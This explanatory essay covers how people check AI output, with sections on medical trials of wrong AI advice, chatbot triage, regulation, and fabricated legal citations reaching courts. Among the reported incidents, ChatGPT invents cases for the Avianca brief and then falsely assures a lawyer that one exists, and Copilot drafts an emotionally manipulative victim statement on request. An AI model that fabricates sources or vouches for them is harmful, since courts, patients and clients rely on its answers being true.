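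Shared reliance can also lower the quality of decisions across a whole market. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analyse two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, which may already have led the first firm to a poor choice. If the second firm made its own ranking, it would judge the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither adopted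 it. A nearly perfect algorithm wouldn't have this effect, because its second choice would be the second-best candidate.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that, in a more general version of the model, firms that choose rankings for themselves always achieve at least half the total value they could achieve by coordinating. They call this reassuring, and it does rule out a collapse, but it still allows a large loss. The guarantee also assumes that every ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. If that assumption fails badly enough, there is no limit to the loss.

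Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms ranking at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. These rejections aren't necessarily mistakes, since 20 firms with perfect judgement would all reject the same 75%. But an applicant whom one model wrongly marks down has less chance of an interview at the next firm than if the firms' rankings were unrelated.

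Sharing a model can lead many institutions to make the same mistake at once, even if it doesn't increase the average number of mistakes. Suppose 100 clinics each have a 1% chance of getting a particular drug interaction wrong. If their errors are independent, on average one clinic will get it wrong, and a pharmacist who deals with several clinics may notice that its answer differs from the rest. If all 100 use the same model, there is a 99% chance that none of them gets it wrong and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is still one clinic, but when the model is wrong, no clinic gives a different answer that could reveal the mistake. A similar concern arises when many investors trade on the same advice.

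### When is a check worth its cost?

Nobody can check everything, so a professional needs a rule for deciding what to check. A check prevents a loss only if the answer is wrong and the check catches the error. It is therefore worth making when:

chance of error × detection rate × loss > cost of checking

Suppose an AI system's contract summaries are wrong 4% of the time, a reviewer catches 40% of the errors, and an undetected error costs the client $10,000. Reviewing a summary then saves the client an average of 0.04 × 0.4 × $10,000, or $160. If the review costs $20 of the reviewer's time, she should do it. If an undetected error would cost only $500, the review saves an average of $8 and she should skip it.

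When a model states a well-calibrated confidence for each answer, the same rule gives a cut-off for review. If a review costs $20 and catches 40% of errors, it pays to check any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong when an error costs $500, or more than a 0.5% chance when an error costs $10,000. A firm that checks only answers below 90% confidence would be checking the right ones in the first case and far too few in the second.

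When a check catches few errors, switching to a better one can make more sense than giving up on checking. Suppose errors in a contract summary would cost $400 on average if nobody checked it. If skimming the summary costs $2 and catches 10% of errors, it saves $40 on average, for a net gain of $38. Comparing the summary with the contract might cost $60 and catch 90%, saving $360 for a net gain of $300.

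The rule also holds only if reviewers never make a right answer wrong. If a reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct summaries, and each such change also costs $10,000, these mistakes lose an average of $96 per summary and reduce the value of the review from $160 to $64. This matters more as systems improve, because reviewers have more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking a system requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, perhaps because the second system's mistakes were easier to spot.

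People already follow something like this rule informally. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of monitoring in which people choose what information to look at by weighing its expected value against the effort of getting it. The users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their oversight of AI to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. But they relied on their own perception of the stakes, and some noticed only later that they had stopped paying attention.

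Even someone who applies the rule carefully can check too little if they pay for the check but bear only part of the loss. A firm that expects to pay only $400 of the client's $10,000 loss will value the review at $6.40 and skip it, although it is worth $160 to the firm and client together.

Applying the rule also requires an estimate of the error rate, which comes mostly from checking. If a firm correctly decides that its summaries are reliable enough not to need review and stops checking them altogether, it won't find out when a new type of contract doubles the error rate.

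## What happens when clinicians and patients receive wrong AI advice?

Several teams have measured how wrong AI advice affects doctors by giving them cases with known answers, mostly invented patients or old scans, and planting errors in the advice. Other researchers have studied the mistakes real systems make and how doctors' skills change after they have worked with AI for a while.

### A trial with planted errors

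*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, called for errors that were subtle and clinically significant but identifiable by a trained doctor.

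Three physicians scored each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

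These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, and all six cases were about equally hard, physicians with flawed advice got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases where the advice contained an error. Some of them never saw the error, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The flawed advice misled many physicians, but if it affected only those who consulted ChatGPT, they still diagnosed roughly half of these cases correctly.

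Because chance decided who got the flawed advice, the errors almost certainly caused the gap. But no group worked without AI, so the gap combines two effects. Suppose a physician would have missed a blood clot in the lung by herself. Correct advice would have rescued her and flawed advice would not, so she adds to the gap even though the flawed advice did not make her any worse. The trial also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the 20 hours of training helped. (The team has since tested a behavioural nudge against automation bias on 72 physicians.)

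*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

An error rate of 50% is far higher than any hospital would accept. If only 5% of recommendations were flawed and each did the same damage, first-choice accuracy would fall by about 1.4 points instead of 14. Each error might do more damage, though, because doctors who rarely see errors would probably stop looking for them, as operators of reliable automation do.

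Doctors also follow wrong advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. Some of the harm in Qazi's trial may therefore come from taking advice from any source, and replacing the AI with a hurried colleague would not necessarily avoid it.

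### Wrong suggestions on scans

Radiologists were even more easily misled in a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the experiment the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

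Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians cope with wrong AI predictions. They showed hospital clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model did not correct this, although the highlights could have shown clinicians that the model was relying on the wrong parts of the image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

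Experience seems to offer some protection, as it did in the mammography experiment, but the evidence is mixed. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians and made no difference to specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. But in an older study that Roy and colleagues cite, computer-aided detection raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers, who had more correct judgements to lose.

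People may also find it hard to tell when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The rankings improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did, so they knew it had changed their minds but apparently not whether it had helped. The exercise used only one case.

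### When the errors are the system's own

A trial in lung pathology appears much more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without a real AI system, at least four weeks apart, producing 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it. A pathologist who had been right alone adopted a wrong prediction from the system in only 12 pairs (0.2%).

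The system was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of them (77.5%). That rate would indicate severe overreliance if every match counted, but in 81 of the 93 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. A stricter measure is how often she abandoned a correct answer. She had been right without AI in 34 of the 120 readings, and she switched to the system's wrong answer in 12 of those (35%).

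That 35% is imprecise. All eight pathologists read the same cases, so the 120 readings come from 15 cases that the system got wrong. Even if the 34 readings were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Pathologists also sometimes change their minds between two readings of the same slide. In 20 other pairs of readings, they went from right to wrong although the system was correct, so the system may not have caused all 12 switches.

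| | Advice that was wrong | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 12 of 40 suggestions | 79.7% (with correct suggestions) | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 12 of 40 suggestions | 82.3% (with correct suggestions) | 45.5% |
| Written cases in Pakistan | 3 of 6 recommendations | 90.5% (with error-free advice) | about 62% (estimated) |
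| Lung pathology | 120 of 5,264 readings | 28% (same cases without AI) | 22% |

The results differ mainly because the wrong advice fell on cases of different difficulty. Qazi and Dratsch chose which advice to corrupt, and most of their participants could diagnose those cases when the advice was sound. The pathology system made its own mistakes, on cases that the pathologists found very hard. They got only 28% of these right without help, so bad advice could turn few correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

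The rate at which advice turns right answers into wrong ones is the product of two numbers:

harm rate = P(AI wrong and doctor right alone) × P(doctor switches, given that)

In the pathology trial, this is 0.65% × 35%, or about 0.2%. An experiment with planted errors can estimate the second percentage, but the researchers largely set the first. A hospital therefore can't predict from Qazi's trial how many of its patients AI will harm. It also can't assume the 0.2% applies to another system, because a model that fails on cases doctors find easy would have a much larger first percentage even with the same overall accuracy.

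The pathologists made more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In 797 pairs, the pathologist had been wrong when working alone and the system was right. The pathologists accepted the correction in 473 of these and stayed wrong in 324, which is 27 times the 12 harmful switches. If they had always copied the system, they would have been right 97.7% of the time.

A warning about the 15 cases the system got wrong could still have helped the pathologists. When Guo, Zhang and colleagues later sorted all the cases by the system's confidence, which the pathologists never saw, all 15 errors were among the 242 cases with the lowest confidence. A laboratory that gave extra attention to those cases, 37% of the total, would have covered every error the system made, although 15 errors are too few to show that the pattern would hold elsewhere. The extra attention would also have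 had to come from people who could do better than 28% on those 15 cases.

### Do doctors lose skill?

Doctors who rely on an AI system may get less practice in the skills they need to catch its errors. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly showed such a loss, in colonoscopy.

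During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors used it on some days and not on others. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

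In the three months before the AI system arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. When the doctors used AI in the second period, their detection rate was 25.3%, somewhat higher than without it but no higher than before the system arrived.

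If using AI on some days makes doctors less attentive on days without it, a trial of an AI detection system that compares the two kinds of day will exaggerate the system's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility about earlier randomised trials, which found on average that AI increased detection by about eight percentage points.

But Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 could also have lowered detection in the second period, both with and without AI. It freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The new patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, since the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.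 The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand saw the largest falls, which could partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, especially for doctors averaging 27.6 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused without the system. Such a change in behaviour might quickly reverse. Detection of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not fall (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). The doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to show a difference.

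A Norwegian trial tested how well doctors detect polyps after they stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI detection system. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. For experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last.

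These results are compatible with the Polish ones. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any effect may fade once AI is removed. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a real loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp ranges from a 24% decrease to a 12% increase. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The trial counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over more than a year could have hidden a loss.

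Learning with AI might help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, linked early training with a detection system to better colonoscopies later, but they studied only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors may have improved with practice over that time. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that researchers need more studies to confirm the loss of skill. Trials that randomly assign doctors to periods with and without AI would separate its effect from changes in patients and workload.

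### Patients who ask a chatbot

Patients usually know less than doctors about which advice is wrong and which symptoms are worth mentioning. In a randomised experiment published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public medical scenarios and asked them to name a likely condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used a language model and others used their usual sources. The models identified relevant conditions in most scenarios when the researchers gave them the full text, but people who used the same models did no better than people who used their usual sources.

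The failure arose largely in the conversations between participants and models. Participants often left out important details, and they did not reliably pick the right condition from the several that the models suggested. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain and got opposite advice, one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A hospital or regulator can't judge a patient-facing chatbot by its examination score, because exam questions present facts that somebody has already selected and organised.

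Simulated patients aren't an adequate substitute for real ones either. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical examination cases. Turning a case into a conversation with a simulated patient changed accuracy by at most six percentage points. Accuracy fell markedly only when the simulated patient expressed biased beliefs. In Bean's experiment, by contrast, ordinary people had trouble without being told to act biased. A simulated patient who supplies every relevant symptom when asked makes a chatbot look safer than it is.

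Even when an AI gives patients correct information, the conversation can leave them unable to judge its answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to adopt it as their own. But physicians who saw the AI's recommendation before forming a judgement became more likely to defer to it.

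Wrong advice could do the most damage in triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, on written cases. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it advised some simulated patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two rather than go to an emergency department. The study tested only the chatbot's recommendations, so it could not show how many real patients would have followed them or gone to hospital anyway.

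### Harm outside the laboratory

Much of this evidence comes from simulations. Qazi's patients were fictional, Dratsch's AI system did not exist, and the lung pathologists' answers in the trial did not affect anyone's treatment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnosis with language models uses fixed written cases or structured tasks. Such studies may exaggerate the harm, because a real doctor can order another test or notice that a treatment isn't working. They may also understate it, because written cases supply facts that a doctor on a ward would have to find, and participants have several uninterrupted minutes to think about them.

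Roy and colleagues cite a large study by Fenton and colleagues of older mammography software in ordinary practice. Discrimination between cancers and healthy scans was lower with computer-aided detection (0.871) than without it (0.919). This shows that a detection aid can make care worse, but the software was much weaker than current AI, so the result may not apply to today's systems.

A recent trial with real patients found no sign that doctors copied a language model. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot prepared information before patients saw a specialist. A program trained to distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it did little better than chance, and the two groups showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment. The paper calls this compelling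 evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's output, which seems too strong. If the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions as the doctors, copying would leave no trace in the notes. The results also don't show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had made a serious error.

Doctors have published individual cases of harm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and needed hospital treatment. His doctors did not have his conversations with the chatbot, so they could not confirm exactly what it told him.

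Case reports like this one show that harm occurs but not how often. Harm from advice that a doctor accepts may be harder to find, because the patient's record will usually show the doctor's decision but not the AI recommendation behind it. A hospital could investigate such cases only if it kept the AI's original output alongside the doctor's final note.

### What US and UK rules require

US law relies heavily on health professionals' ability to check AI advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises them can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that it doesn't analyse medical images or signals. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. Detection systems for colonoscopy analyse images, so their makers need the Food and Drug Administration's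 permission to sell them. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. In guidance revised in January 2026, the agency relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

The law requires that doctors be able to review the reasons for a recommendation, but Qazi's trial shows that they may follow a wrong one even when they can check it. The physicians in the trial had other references, about 12 minutes per case and training in how to evaluate AI output. Jabbour's experiment suggests that showing doctors the reasons does not guarantee that they will catch an error either. A better test would measure how often doctors catch the software's errors when they use it as intended.

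In the UK, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating patients is generally a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, even if a doctor makes the final decision. The maker must show that the software meets safety and performance requirements and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. For the lowest-risk class, the maker can declare compliance without an outside assessment. Since June 2025, makers selling in Great Britain have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring their devices in use and reporting serious incidents. NHS standards in England require both the supplier of health software and the organisation that installs it to assess the clinical risks.

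In both countries, whether the device rules cover a product depends largely on the purpose its maker intends. The rules usually won't cover a general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for medical use, even if a patient uses it to decide whether to go to hospital.

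## Why do invented citations still reach the courts?

A lawyer can check a citation much more easily than a doctor can check a diagnosis, because a judgment either appears in the law reports or doesn't. Looking it up takes a few minutes and is often free. Yet lawyers and people representing themselves still cite cases that don't exist, more than three years after the first well-known example.

### How ChatGPT's cases reached a judge

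Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Judge Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, describes what Mata's lawyers did next.

Steven Schwartz, who did the research, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was like a "super search engine". He first told it to argue his position, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up.

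Schwartz looked for the full text of one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He told the court he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get. His testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched before filing the brief or only before defending it. He couldn't appear in that court himself, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases, which automation researchers would call complacency. Schwartz's mistake was closer to automation bias, since he kept ChatGPT's answer despite having evidence against it.

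They filed the brief on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Reading them should have raised doubts, because one of them, *Varghese*, starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by another man whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight.

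Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case existed and that Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases, carried it. His first account to the court suggested that this assurance had misled him. In his second, he said that he had asked only in May, after the court threatened sanctions, and that he already suspected the answer was false. Either way, asking ChatGPT was a poor check, because a model can repeat a wrong answer when asked again.

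Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca or the court first raised it. The fake citations were also easy to repeat by accident. The lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm listed three of them as authorities in their own brief, then noticed the mistake and corrected it.

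### What the count of cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. It contained 712 cases in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). By late November 2026 it contained 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

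Many of these cases involve people who have no lawyer. Of 50 decisions that Charlotin lists from 9 to 23 January 2026, 28 concern people representing themselves, 21 lawyers and one a prosecutor. Two weeks may not be typical of the whole database, but a similar pattern appears in Britain. The *Guardian*, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), reports that most of the year's errors there came from people without legal qualifications, often in employment tribunals.

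We can't work out from the total how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Suppose courts find false citations in 1,000 of 100,000 AI-assisted filings one year and in 1,500 of 300,000 the next. The count would rise by half even though the rate halved, from 1% to 0.5%.

A case also enters the database only if a court notices the problem and discusses it in a decision that Charlotin can find. He includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. He marks the AI tool as "implied" in 44 of the 50 January cases, and only three entries name a product, so it is hard to tell from the list which systems cause the most trouble. The barrister Matthew Lee also counts suspected as well as confirmed cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). According to the Ukrainian legal newspaper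 Закон і Бізнес, in *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), Lee thinks his total may be only a small part of the true number because many lower-court rulings are never published.

Robert reports that Charlotin's figures fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. He may be right, but the recent figures will probably rise. The 2026 cases total 1,390, which leaves 944 in the database from earlier years, but it held only 712 cases at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, Charlotin has added more than 200 older decisions since then, and he will presumably find more from this autumn.

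### Three cases from 2026

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the lawyer Heather Hersh to pay $2,500 over a reply brief written largely or entirely by AI. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) lists 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. One of the quotations was attributed to the opposing side's brief, although that side's lawyers were certain to read it and best placed to recognise it as false. Hersh was defending a colleague against sanctions for failing to investigate a client's claim. She first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and she admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly.

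Elrod also observes that fabrications now often consist of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. One example is the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026). The court had appointed Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years' experience, to represent a man who could not afford a lawyer. Howe had a member of staff upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from the company behind Westlaw, and then spent six hours adding to the draft it produced. The judges grew suspicious partly because the file was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

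All the authorities Howe cited were real, but three quotations attributed to them were not. His brief also said that the court in one earlier case had reversed a sentence increase based on the defendant's leadership role, when it had upheld the increase. Six hours of editing hadn't exposed any of these errors. The Sixth Circuit removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the bodies that could discipline him. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

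In England, a prosecutor's superior missed an invented precedent in her written reasons. The senior prosecutor, at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), reviewed a decision to charge a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11, and decided in April 2026 to continue. Her reasons referred three times to *R v J*, a 2024 decision that doesn't exist. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. Nobody outside the CPS could check the citation until the CPS disclosed the record in October, when the boy's lawyers found the error.

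The prosecutor said she had meant a real case from 2009. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but decided that the error made no difference, because the legal principles she had relied on were not wrong. Rose (2026) adds in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the CPS had admitted in July to citing AI-invented cases in an extradition appeal.

The *Guardian* understands that *R v J* came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have decided to consult an AI system. The CPS has strict rules, including human checks of AI output, but staff may not think of those rules when an ordinary search returns a written answer above the links.

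### What specialist tools can and can't fix

Products made for lawyers usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches real legal sources for passages that seem relevant and a language model writes an answer from them. This should make invented cases rarer. But the search can return a case on a different point, and the model can misstate a case even when the search found the right one.

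*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools, figures that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites. The study counted any answer that got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the figures don't measure how often the tools invented cases. It also tested versions from 2024, and some of its questions contained deliberate mistakes, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often the tools of late 2026 fail in everyday use. *Farris* shows that the problem outlasted those versions, since Howe's office bought CoCounsel in August 2025, but a single brief can't provide a new error rate.

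A lawyer might reasonably keep using such tools despite the errors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, law students completed six legal tasks without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves real sources. Both systems improved the quality of the students' work and made them more productive on most of the tasks. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI.

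That trial examined finished work that the students had been able to correct, so it comes closer to measuring what a client would receive than a test of the software alone. However, the students had no clients and risked no sanctions, and developers have since replaced o1-preview with much stronger models. The trial suggests that AI may save time without adding errors, but a firm would need to measure both with its own lawyers and current software.

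A specialist product's reputation can also make people less careful. Charlotin lists a lawsuit against Google in which a lawyer cited a non-existent Wisconsin case that he attributed to Bloomberg Law, an established research service. The judge called the mistake inadvertent and declined to impose sanctions. The Sixth Circuit was stricter in *Farris*, warning that lawyers must understand how a tool can go wrong even when it comes from a trusted company.

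### Real cases and bad arguments

Confirming that a case exists is the easiest part of checking a legal argument, and it misses many of the errors described above.

| Question the lawyer asks | Error she could catch |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | *Varghese* in the Avianca brief |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | Howe's three quotations |
| Did the court decide what the brief says it decided? | A sentence increase that Howe's brief described as reversed |
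| Is this the best argument for the client? | A stronger defence that the draft leaves out |

Software can answer the first question almost instantly and can often answer the second. To answer the third, someone has to read the case and understand what was in dispute. Answering the last requires much of the legal research that the lawyer hoped to avoid by using AI.

Court records probably make errors that are easy to spot look more common than they are. Of Charlotin's 50 January cases, 47 involve at least one invented case, and the other three involve only false quotations, misdescribed law or similar errors. An opponent who can't find a cited case will say so at once. If the case is real but the brief overstates it, the judge may find the argument unconvincing and never mention AI.

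Some legal errors come without any citation to check. In his first exchange with ChatGPT, Schwartz got the answer that the effect of bankruptcy on the time limit depended on the law of the country where he sued, but Castel points out that courts have generally read the treaty as creating uniform time limits. The answer cited no cases, so a program that verified citations would have found nothing wrong with it. Schwartz had also asked for an argument in favour of his position rather than an assessment of it, which made contrary authority less likely to appear.

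An argument can hurt a client even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks an AI system to draft a defence to an eviction. The draft accurately explains that the tenant stopped paying after the heating failed, cites real cases and asks for more time to pay. If local law allowed the tenant to withhold the rent, the draft leaves out her best defence. The landlord has no reason to point out the omission, and the judge may decide only the question the parties raised. The tenant could lose her home without anyone recording an AI error.

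AI can also distort evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), a report on AI problems in that year's published judgments, describes a police officer who used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's personal statement. He gave it a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for a statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but it refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence. Checking such a statement means asking the witness whether it says what she thinks, and she may agree to a moving draft that she would never have written.

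### When the error is in the ruling

Two US federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings in the summer of 2025 after the parties pointed out the mistakes. According to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions*, an opinion from Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey misstated the outcomes of cases and contained fake quotations, and an order from Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi referred to parties, allegations and sworn declarations that didn't exist.

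Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, to draft the order from material in the case file. The court then published an early draft that had not been through his usual reviews. Wingate had earlier called the errors "clerical", meaning that they did not affect the core legal reasoning. That is hard to accept fully, because a judge decides whether to grant an emergency order partly on the evidence, and some of the evidence his order described did not exist.

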